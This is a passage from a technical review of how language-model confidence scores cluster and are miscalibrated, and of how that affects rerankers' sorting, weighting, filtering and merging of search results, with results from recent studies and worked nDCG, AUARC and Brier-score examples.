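Rerankers state confidence above 0.8 for most of their rankings, and experiments on classification show in detail how such values cluster. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3 32B labeled 872 film reviews as positive or negative and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers.

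The other three datasets gave similar results. The one closest to reranking contains 8,604 pairs of a search query and a product, which the model had to sort into exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products. The model used 11 different confidence values across all the pairs. On average over the four datasets, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen3's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Letting the models reason first lowered these shares only to 89% and 90%.

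Few confidence values also mean few possible cutoffs. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of the film labels leaves a set that is 97.9% correct. The next possible cutoff discards 39.7%, so anyone who needs 98% accuracy has to discard another sixth of the labels.

### How clustering distorts comparisons

Researchers often compare confidence methods using the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are progressively rejected. A larger area under the curve (AUARC) is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 once every answer is rejected. When confidence takes only a few values, the curve has only a few points, and the area depends on how one interpolates between them.

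Suppose a model labels 70% of cases correctly and states 95 every time. A confidence cutoff then rejects either none of the answers, which leaves accuracy at 0.7, or all of them, where accuracy is 1 by convention. Drawing a straight line between these two points gives an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.85, as if accuracy rose steadily with each rejected answer. A step, which holds accuracy at 0.7 until the next real cutoff, gives 0.70, about what random confidence would get. The straight line therefore adds 0.15 to the score, even though the stated confidence contains no information about which answers are correct.

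Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways for Qwen3 32B:

| Source of confidence | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Share of the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four runs | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, after asking for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Mean stated confidence over four runs | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
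| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

When step interpolation replaces straight-line interpolation, agreement between runs (self-consistency) drops from first place to last, while token probability, which rarely repeats a value, keeps its rank. Random confidence scores 0.652 with step interpolation. The researchers found straight-line interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies, so some published advantages of self-consistency may come from the interpolation method.

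### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an expected value, with $x_i$ as the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ as the units digit:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\cdot P(x_i=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\cdot P(x_{i+1}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes a confidence of 95 for two answers, and the units digit is practically certain to be 5 in both. For the first answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, so the weighted average is 89 + 5 = 94. For the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the average is 86 + 5 = 91. The formula is an approximation because the units digit's probabilities depend on which tens digit the model has just written.

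With the weighted values, the number of distinct values on the product searches rose from 11 to 2,227. Average AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, and reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews required rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234, so the weighted values are hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and are about as overconfident. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a finer choice of cutoffs. The method needs access to token probabilities. Taking the mean of four stated values does about as well but uses four times as many tokens.

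### Round numbers

One reason for the clustering is that models write some numbers far more readily than others. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's answers. Gemini gave 100 as its confidence for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

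Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the stated values were multiples of five, though only 15 of the 74 possible values are. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 should mean no confidence, the answers clustered even closer to the top. A habit of writing round numbers explains the gaps between 90, 95 and 100, but not why models so rarely write 30 or 50, which are just as round.

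They recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All the models scored better with it on a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, given the difficulty of the task. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. But part of the improvement may be an artefact, because the measure splits confidence into high and low at fixed cutoffs of 0.9 or 0.95, which fall between different whole numbers on each scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues got almost the same AUARC with a scale from 0 to 9 as with one from 0 to 100.

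Clustered confidence values can still be informative. In Dai and Wang's tests on the usual scale, average AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so even a model that mostly alternated between 90, 95 and 100 tended to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The tests used questions with one correct answer, though, and the older models that Guo and colleagues tested showed no comparable ability with rankings.

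### What the stated number is based on

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal computations of Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and rated its answers, to find out whether it works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. Gemma processes text strictly from left to right, so nothing it computes at the line break can depend on the request that follows.

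They took the hidden state at that line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Swaps between answers of similar confidence had much less effect, which rules out general disruption as the cause. Gemma had therefore computed something like a rating right after the answer and retrieved it later.

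This rating reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe on the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, than the answer's average token probability, which reached 0.75 and requires no extra computation.

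In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. They had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual shares. A second probe, trained to predict the stated confidence, relied on an almost perpendicular direction in the hidden states (a cosine below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that models are overconfident mainly because their stated confidence doesn't use the accuracy signal they already have. Their correction measures this signal and shifts the hidden states until the stated confidence matches it, which improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

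The right angle alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because many features of a hidden state vary together, and two probes can use different directions and still give similar readings. In a second result, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy agreed slightly when the model only rated its chances, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same output, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. This result bears more directly on rerankers, because a reranker that adds "Confidence: 0.85" to its list also does the task and rates itself in one output.

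Neither study tested rankings, and a list of 100 identifiers differs a lot from a trivia answer of a few words. Guo and colleagues successfully trained Qwen2.5 7B to estimate the quality of its rankings, which would fit a readout failure, but the training could equally have taught the model a new way to judge passages.

### Training on human preferences

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suspected that reward models give extra credit for sounding sure. They tested this on about 3,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of the same answer, added "Confidence:" with a random number from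 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other, and recorded which copy scored higher.

| Reward model | High-confidence copy wins, better answers | High-confidence copy wins, worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 60% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% |
| The same Llama model after the correction | 64% | 38% |

An ideal reward model would prefer high stated confidence on better answers and low stated confidence on worse ones. When Leng and colleagues attached high confidence scores to the worse answers and low ones to the better answers, ArmoRM preferred the worse answer in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when the answers had no confidence scores. The bias toward high stated confidence is much smaller in Tulu 2, a language model trained directly on preference pairs that can also serve as a reward model.

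Their main remedy, PPO-M, trains the reward model further before the language model learns from it. (PPO is the usual algorithm for that last step.) For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, each in a copy with high confidence $h$ and one with low confidence $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

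$R$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the chosen answer scores higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the second is small when the rejected answer scores higher with low confidence than with high confidence. The confidence scores are random, so nobody has to label how confident an answer should be.

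In a control experiment, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with requests for confidence in some of the prompts but left the reward model's bias in place. The biased reward model produced uniformly high confidence on three of the twelve tests. On one of these, school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, the trained model had an accuracy of 0.105, an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A model that rated every answer 10 out of 10 would get the same figures, since its ECE would be 1 − 0.105 = 0.895.

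It is less clear that ordinary preference training, where no prompt asks for a confidence score, makes models overconfident. Publicly available versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B stated high confidence more often after preference training than before. But when Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B themselves, ordinary preference training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve tests, partly because accuracy rose.

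PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve tests, but a higher AUROC in only five. It lowered the model's stated confidence but didn't reliably make that confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, so it would be little help in choosing between rankings or answers.

### Training on checkable answers

Newer models also learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares this training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to output the correct label directly. The paper measures confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such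 as "B" or "Unsafe", rather than as a number in the model's output.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 8B had an accuracy of 80.5% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168 before extra training. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy to 83.8% but lowered the ECE only to 0.148. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy only to 81.3% but cut the ECE to 0.060. Qwen3 was thus already overconfident before the extra training, and reinforcement learning did not correct the overconfidence.

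Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to how confident the models already were in their decisions before training. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the untrained models, and in at least 94% of them the final token, which gives the decision, had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's own outputs more likely than others, and these models produced almost no outputs with moderate confidence that it could reinforce.

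They then replaced the reasoning before the final token with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The decision switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The token seems to copy the conclusion of whatever reasoning comes before it, because if its probability reflected a judgement about the question, the mismatch should have lowered it. This also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of training, because the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning. Their better calibration may come as much from having no conclusion to copy as from the training method.

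Other studies disagree about how reinforcement learning affects confidence and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence in mathematics answers rises further during such training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models trained this way, including DeepSeek-R1, were better calibrated than their ordinary chat counterparts, while fine-tuning on written reasoning alone often worsened calibration on factual questions. The effect also depends on the reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), Damani and colleagues also rewarded the model for well-calibrated stated confidence, which improved calibration without lowering accuracy. MIT's EECS department, which announced the work, says calibration error fell by up to 90%.

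### Reasoning before scoring a passage

The evidence on training comes from classification and question answering. The evidence on reasoning also includes ranking experiments, but these use the probability the model assigns to "true" as a passage's relevance score, rather than a number the model states.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, trained two kinds of pointwise reranker on the same 386,000 query-passage pairs. One outputs "true" or "false" directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. With Qwen3 8B, the direct reranker scored an nDCG@10 of 0.268 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that take reasoning to match with documents, and the reasoning reranker scored 0.207. On BEIR, a mix of standard search collections, they scored 0.437 and 0.393. The reasoning reranker's probabilities on BEIR were also less well calibrated, with an expected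 calibration error (ECE) of 0.151, against 0.105 for the direct reranker.

Reasoning also made the rerankers output "true" more often. On MS MARCO queries, the 8B reasoning reranker output "true" for 35.9% of the relevant passages and 14.5% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 25.5% and 5.8% for the direct reranker. If ten of 100 candidates were relevant, reasoning would add about one relevant passage and eight irrelevant ones to those marked "true".

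A reranker could still put those irrelevant passages below the relevant ones by giving them lower scores. But Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, found that reasoning nearly eliminates intermediate scores. Their direct reranker, based on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning version scored almost none between 0.1 and 0.9 and 29.0% above 0.9. So a passage that covers half of the query scores nearly the same as one that answers it fully.

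They also switched off the reasoning by inserting one sentence to mark the thinking as finished. The share of middle scores rose to 21.4%, and average nDCG@10 on BRIGHT rose from 0.278 to 0.308, but the same model became worse at classifying passages as relevant or irrelevant. Classification only requires putting each passage on the correct side of a cutoff, while ranking depends on the differences among passages on the same side. Switching off the reasoning did not help the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose BRIGHT score fell from 0.156 to 0.116.

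*Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to improve the scores that reasoning rerankers produce. Reinforcement learning raised their classification accuracy to the level of direct rerankers in eight of nine comparisons, but the reasoning rerankers' nDCG@10 stayed lower in all nine, by 0.003 to 0.037. Training on relevance grades from 0 to 4 improved both kinds but did not close the gap between them. A separate scoring model that read the finished reasoning also performed worse than direct scoring.

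Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to write the label twice, once before the reasoning and once after. On the 2019 TREC queries, sorting by the probability of the first label gave an nDCG@10 of 0.727, and sorting by the second gave 0.682. They attribute the loss to having to express a finely graded signal in written text. But the model may also be copying the first label, which it can still read when it writes the second. A copied label would have a probability near 1 regardless of the reasoning in between. This would match the copying that Yaldiz and colleagues found in classification.

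Listwise rerankers don't score passages individually, so they have no scores for reasoning to push to an extreme, and reasoning hurt their performance much less. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the versions without reasoning scored 0.004 to 0.017 higher on BRIGHT.

The results are more mixed for general-purpose models that weren't trained to rank. Chen and colleagues tested six such models on the 2019 TREC queries, and reasoning changed nDCG@10 by 0.012 or less for five of them. The sixth, the largest Qwen3 model, fell from 0.677 to 0.585. On BRIGHT, reasoning raised Qwen2.5 7B from 0.111 to 0.153 and hurt the other five.

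## What uniform confidence does to sorting, weighting, filtering and merging

The harm from uniform confidence depends on how the search system uses it. The five passages from the earlier example illustrate this. The first search returns them in the order A, B, C, D, E, and only C and E are relevant.

### Sorting

Suppose a reranker gives every passage a confidence of 0.95. The scores don't favour any order, so the program's rule for ties decides. Many programs use a stable sort, which leaves tied items in the order in which they arrived. It returns A, B, C, D, E with the first-stage nDCG of 0.544, and the reranking has changed nothing. If the program breaks ties at random, each relevant passage is equally likely to land in any of the five places, and the average nDCG is

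$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{5}\,(1+0.631+0.5+0.431+0.387)}{1.631}=0.723$$

Random tie-breaking does better here only because this first-stage order is worse than chance. A random order of 100 candidates has an average nDCG@10 of about 0.09 if eight are relevant, and about 0.20 if 20 are. BM25's order averaged 0.374 in the experiments of Guo, Wu and colleagues, so random tie-breaking would lose much of the first search's ranking quality.

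*JudgeRank* (2024) describes a reranker that, in its simpler version, has a language model answer "Yes" or "No" for each document. The system puts the "Yes" documents first and keeps the first-stage order within each group. If the model answers "Yes" every time, the first-stage ranking stays the same.

Ties can also make a worthless score look excellent in a test. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined recommendation tests in which each list holds one relevant item and 30 others, with the relevant item stored first. If all 31 scores are equal, a stable sort leaves the relevant item on top and nDCG@10 is 1, whereas random tie-breaking gives 0.147 on average. On 30,000 lists of beauty products, the result for one score with many ties fell from 0.85 to 0.17 when only the tie rule changed. That score was a count of shared product attributes,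 not a language model's output, but the same thing can happen with any score that takes few values.

If C and E have a confidence of 0.96 and the other three have 0.95, the order is perfect even though the ECE is 0.554. If all five have 0.4, the ECE is zero, but the tie rule again determines the order.

### Weighting

A system may also multiply scores by confidence. Take relevance scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 for A to E. Multiplying all of them by 0.95 gives 0.285, 0.19, 0.665, 0.095 and 0.57, and the order is still C, E, A, B, D. A constant weight $w$ also cancels when a system averages a passage's scores $s_i$ over $n$ runs:

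$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\,s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

Weighting votes by confidence changes little when the confidences are nearly equal. Suppose several runs vote on whether C belongs above A, and each vote is weighted by that run's confidence. If all confidences lie between 0.90 and 0.98, the strongest vote counts at most 1.09 times as much as the weakest. A minority of two could outvote a majority of three only if its votes counted more than 1.5 times as much. With fewer than 25 votes, these weights can only break ties.

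Stretching the differences can help. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models answer each question repeatedly and chose the final answer by a weighted vote. They turn the confidences $c_1,\dots,c_m$ into weights with a softmax, whose temperature $T$ they tune on held-out questions:

$$\tilde c_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

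At a temperature of 0.05, a vote with confidence 0.98 counts about five times as much as one with 0.90. With the best source of confidence tested, a vote over ten answers weighted by the raw values was as accurate as a plain vote over 14.8 answers. With tuned weights, it was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6.

Answers with equal confidence get equal weight at any temperature, and a temperature that is too low exaggerates small differences. On a scale from 0 to 100 with $T$ = 1, one answer rated 95 outweighs 148 answers rated 90, so the answer with the highest rating practically decides the vote. With stated confidence on this scale and at this temperature, the weighted vote over ten answers was 1.4% less accurate than an unweighted vote.

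A vote weighted by confidence can pick a wrong answer even when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which four runs give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each and one run gives the right answer with a weight of 2, so the wrong answer wins by four to two.

### Filtering

A cutoff on uniform scores keeps everything or nothing. If all five passages score 0.95, a cutoff of 0.9 keeps them all, including the three irrelevant ones, and a cutoff of 0.96 leaves the user with no results.

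Confidence that takes only two values may be no more useful than uniform confidence. Suppose a reranker labels each passage and always attaches 0.95 to "relevant" and 0.85 to "irrelevant". A cutoff of 0.9 then keeps exactly the passages labelled "relevant", which the system could do from the labels alone. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of stated confidence on brain scans, proves that whenever confidence depends only on the answer given, a cutoff can accept only a whole class of answers or all of them.

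Filtering discards many correct answers even when confidence is calibrated and somewhat informative. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a quarter of the answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

Scores that cluster at both ends of the scale make reasoning rerankers worse at sorting but help with filtering, because the choice of cutoff matters less. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used a cutoff to turn rerankers' scores into relevance labels. Rank1, a reranker that reasons before scoring, gave most passages a score near 0 or near 1, so moving the cutoff changed little. monoT5 gave more scores in the middle, and its results depended much more on the cutoff.

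### Accepting or rejecting a reranking

A system can use a reranker's confidence in a whole list to decide whether to show the reranked list or the original. Suppose reranking raises nDCG from 0.5 to 0.8 on one query and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 on another. A system that accepts the first reranking and rejects the second has a mean nDCG of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. If the reranker is equally confident both times, any confidence cutoff will accept both rerankings or reject both. Accepting both gives (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and rejecting both gives (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

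Whether to accept a reranking depends on how much it improves the list, so confidence in the new list's quality is not enough. Suppose reranking changes the quality score from 0.9 to 0.8 for one query and from 0.2 to 0.4 for another, and the reranker predicts both new scores exactly. Accepting only rankings with a predicted score above 0.6 would keep the harmful change to the first query and reject the improvement to the second, for a mean score of 0.5. Always accepting would give 0.6, and always rejecting would give 0.55.

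Rerankers help on some queries and hurt on others. In *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B rerank up to 20 passages for questions that take several passages to answer. Across 521 HotpotQA questions, reranking moved the target passage into first place on 207 and out of first place on 95.

Bacellar then trained classifiers to predict, from the scores of the first search, whether skipping the reranker would lose the target passage. Across nine combinations of dataset and list length, the predicted probabilities had an average ECE of 0.025, but their median AUROC was 0.53. The system skipped 42% of the reranking calls and found the target passage 0.8 percentage points less often. Bacellar attributes these savings to the combinations in which skipping seldom does harm, because the classifiers could hardly tell which queries needed the reranker.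 This is close to the case of the five passages at 0.4, since the probabilities are calibrated on average but give little information about individual queries.

Such a gate can work when the model's confidence is informative. In *When Reranking Hurts*, Dabod, Cohen and Stanovsky (2026) reranked the worked examples in a prompt rather than search results. The model first answered with the original examples, and the system reranked them only if the token probabilities of that answer were low. On language-understanding tasks, this cut computation by 54%, and accuracy was 80.8%, against 80.7% for reranking every time. The gate fails when a misleading example makes the model confidently wrong, because the system then leaves the example in place.

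For search, assessing the original list may be more useful than assessing the reranked one. Huo (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, found that for many queries, reranking more than a certain number of candidates brings no gain or makes the results worse. Most standard performance predictors could not identify that number. A predictor based on a language model's assessment of the top ten first-stage results cut the average number of reranked candidates by up to a factor of three without lowering overall quality.

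### Merging two rankers

Search systems often merge two rankings by adding up weighted scores. If each ranker's weight is its confidence, $c_1$ or $c_2$, a passage $d$ gets

$$s(d)=\alpha\,s_1(d)+(1-\alpha)\,s_2(d),\qquad \alpha=\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

If ranker 1 always reports 0.9 and ranker 2 always 0.3, then $\alpha$ is 0.75 for every query. The system seems to weigh the rankers anew each time, but it computes a fixed blend that someone could have written into the program. On a query where ranker 1 is wrong, the blend goes wrong with it:

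| Passage | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Blend with $\alpha$ = 0.75 | Blend with $\alpha$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.250 |
| C (relevant) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| E (relevant) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| nDCG of the order | 0.544 | 1 | 0.571 | 1 |

Ranker 2's order is perfect, but the merged order is hardly better than ranker 1's. Swapping the two confidences on this query would have made the merged order perfect.

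In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) measured the harm from blending two retrievers with fixed weights on seven search collections. They merged BM25 with a dense retriever, which compares queries and documents as vectors, and gave the dense retriever a weight of 0.7. The blend had a higher average score than the dense retriever alone on every collection, but it did worse than the dense retriever on 8% to 21% of queries. The losses were greatest where only BM25 had a relevant document in its top ten. The blend scored below BM25 on 87% to 95% of those queries, with an average loss in nDCG@10 of 0.14 to 0.37 depending on the collection.

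Such queries made up at most 7% of any collection, which is why the heavy weight still helps on average. Even a perfect choice between the two rankers for each query would raise average nDCG@10 by only 0.02 to 0.05 over the blend. Simple features of the query and its scores predicted the blend's failures only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.63 within a collection.

Weights based on stated confidence would probably vary little. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models attributed texts to authors of different ages and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0, with a standard deviation of 5.2, and Claude Fable 5's averaged 67.7, with a standard deviation of 7.0. At those averages, merging the two models' answers by confidence would give DeepSeek a weight of about 0.57. That weight would range only from 0.53 to 0.61 if both models'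 confidence moved one standard deviation in opposite directions. For three of the six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, average confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

Merging programs often start by rescaling each ranker's scores to the range from 0 to 1. They subtract the lowest score and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest. If all the scores are equal, that difference is zero and the formula is undefined. If A has 0.951 and the other four have 0.950, A becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so a difference that may be noise affects the merged scores as much as a large one would.

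### What rescaling can repair

The usual remedy for overconfidence is to learn from labelled cases a function that maps each confidence to a more realistic one. Most such functions preserve order, so a higher confidence never ends up below a lower one. The Brier score shows what they can achieve, because it splits into three parts. With a separate group $b$ for each confidence value $p_b$, $n_b$ of the $N$ cases in it, a success rate of $a_b$ in the group and $a$ overall,

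$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(p_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{error of level}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures how much success rates differ between the groups. Base uncertainty depends only on the cases. If two of five passages are relevant, it is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24.

| Confidence | Error of level | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after the best order-preserving rescaling |
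|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all five | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 0.96 for C and E, 0.95 for the rest | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.95 for C and E, 0.96 for the rest | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

When C and E have the higher value, rescaling can map 0.96 to 1 and 0.95 to 0. The order was already perfect, but now a cutoff of 0.5 also separates C and E from the other three. When all five have 0.95, the best rescaling moves them all to 0.4, so the same cutoff drops all five instead of keeping them. When C and E have the lower value, the best order-preserving function also gives all five 0.4. A function that reversed the order would do better here, but it would help on new queries only if the reranker ordered those backwards too.

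*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part." Its proof that order-preserving functions leave AUROC unchanged is slightly too broad, because it allows functions that turn different values into ties. For example, giving all five passages 0.4 in the wrong-order case raises the AUROC from 0 to 0.5. *proxymate* (2026) avoids this by requiring that different values stay different. The exception is of little use for ranking, since replacing a wrong order with a tie doesn't show which passage is relevant.

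Data from an online marketplace fit this account. In *MLPlatt* (2026), a new rescaling method lowered a variant of ECE to 0.0021, compared with 0.0277 for a standard method. nDCG was 0.5082 with both, but AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.635. If the order within each list of products is the same, this gain must come from comparisons between products in different lists, which sorting a single list doesn't involve.

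Rescaling can still help with merging. In the example above, lowering the overconfident ranker's constant weight from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the nDCG for this query from 0.571 to 0.920, although the blend is still fixed.

A corrected confidence level is also calibrated only for cases like those used to set it. A constant 0.4 has an ECE of zero for the five passages, but 0.2 for a query with one relevant passage in five. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that confidence calibrated on a whole set of cases can be badly wrong on parts of it.

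### Separating queries and separating candidates

Confidence can vary between queries and still be uniform within each one. A model might give 0.8 to every passage for one query and 0.2 to every passage for another. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers each question repeatedly, with a confidence of 0.95 in every answer to an easy question and 0.05 in every answer to a hard one, matching its success rate on each. Such confidence scores well in tests that pool answers from different questions, but it cannot help to choose between two answers to the same question.

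The covariance of confidence $s$ and correctness $y$ shows where the good figures come from. It is the sum of a part between questions and a part within them:

$$\text{Cov}(s,y)=\text{Cov}(\bar s_q,\bar y_q)+\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\text{Cov}(s,y\mid q)\bigr]$$

$\bar s_q$ and $\bar y_q$ are the averages for question $q$. In the imagined case, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the first part is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the second is zero. The same formula holds for passages and queries, but only the second part is useful for sorting the candidates for a single query.

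Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measure within-question discrimination. They pair every correct answer $r$ in the set $R_q^+$ with every wrong answer $r'$ to the same question in $R_q^-$, and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence $c$:

$$\text{WQD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\sum_{r\in R_q^+}\sum_{r'\in R_q^-}\mathbb{I}\bigl(c(r)>c(r')\bigr),\qquad N=\sum_q|R_q^+|\cdot|R_q^-|$$

Read literally, the formula gives ties no credit, so uniform confidence would score 0. But the paper treats 50% as chance level, which suggests that its figures give ties half credit.

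The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with 30 answers to each question. They measured confidence in four ways: the model's rating of its answer as 0 or 1, its rating from 0 to 100, the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the probability of "1" when the model had to choose between 0 and 1. The last column gives the share of answers saved by using a confidence-weighted vote over ten answers instead of a plain vote with the same accuracy.

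| Source of confidence | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated source was the least useful for choosing among answers to one question, while within-question discrimination ranked the four sources correctly by usefulness. The comparison covers only four sources, and the middle two saved almost the same amount. But the top and bottom rows come from the same prompt, and using the probability of "1" instead of the digit the model wrote raised discrimination by ten percentage points.

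Even 62.3% is low. Choosing the answer with the highest probability of "1", without a vote, gave accuracy 4.5% below that of a plain vote over ten answers. The 62.3% figure also varied by model and task, from 53.5% for Qwen2.5 72B on reasoning puzzles to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on school mathematics.

Newer models show a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues computed four measures of certainty from the token probabilities of five models, including Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, certainty predicted which questions a model tends to get right better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The best measure averaged 0.740 on the first task and 0.615 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. Part of this gap comes from questions that a model always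 or never gets right. Without them, the first average falls to 0.666, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

The same measure reached an AUROC of 0.799 with all answers pooled and 0.583 over pairs from the same question. The pooled score is higher because 99% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from different questions.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more favourable result for stated confidence, which separated right from wrong attempts at equally difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. So stated confidence reflects more than difficulty. But this is an easier test than comparing two answers to one question, because equally difficult questions can still differ in other ways that affect confidence.

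None of these experiments ranked passages, which may be easier to tell apart than the answers they tested. The model rated wrong answers that it had generated itself, so each was already plausible enough for it to produce. A reranker's candidates come from a search program, and many of them merely share words with the query.

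## The probability of "yes" as a relevance score

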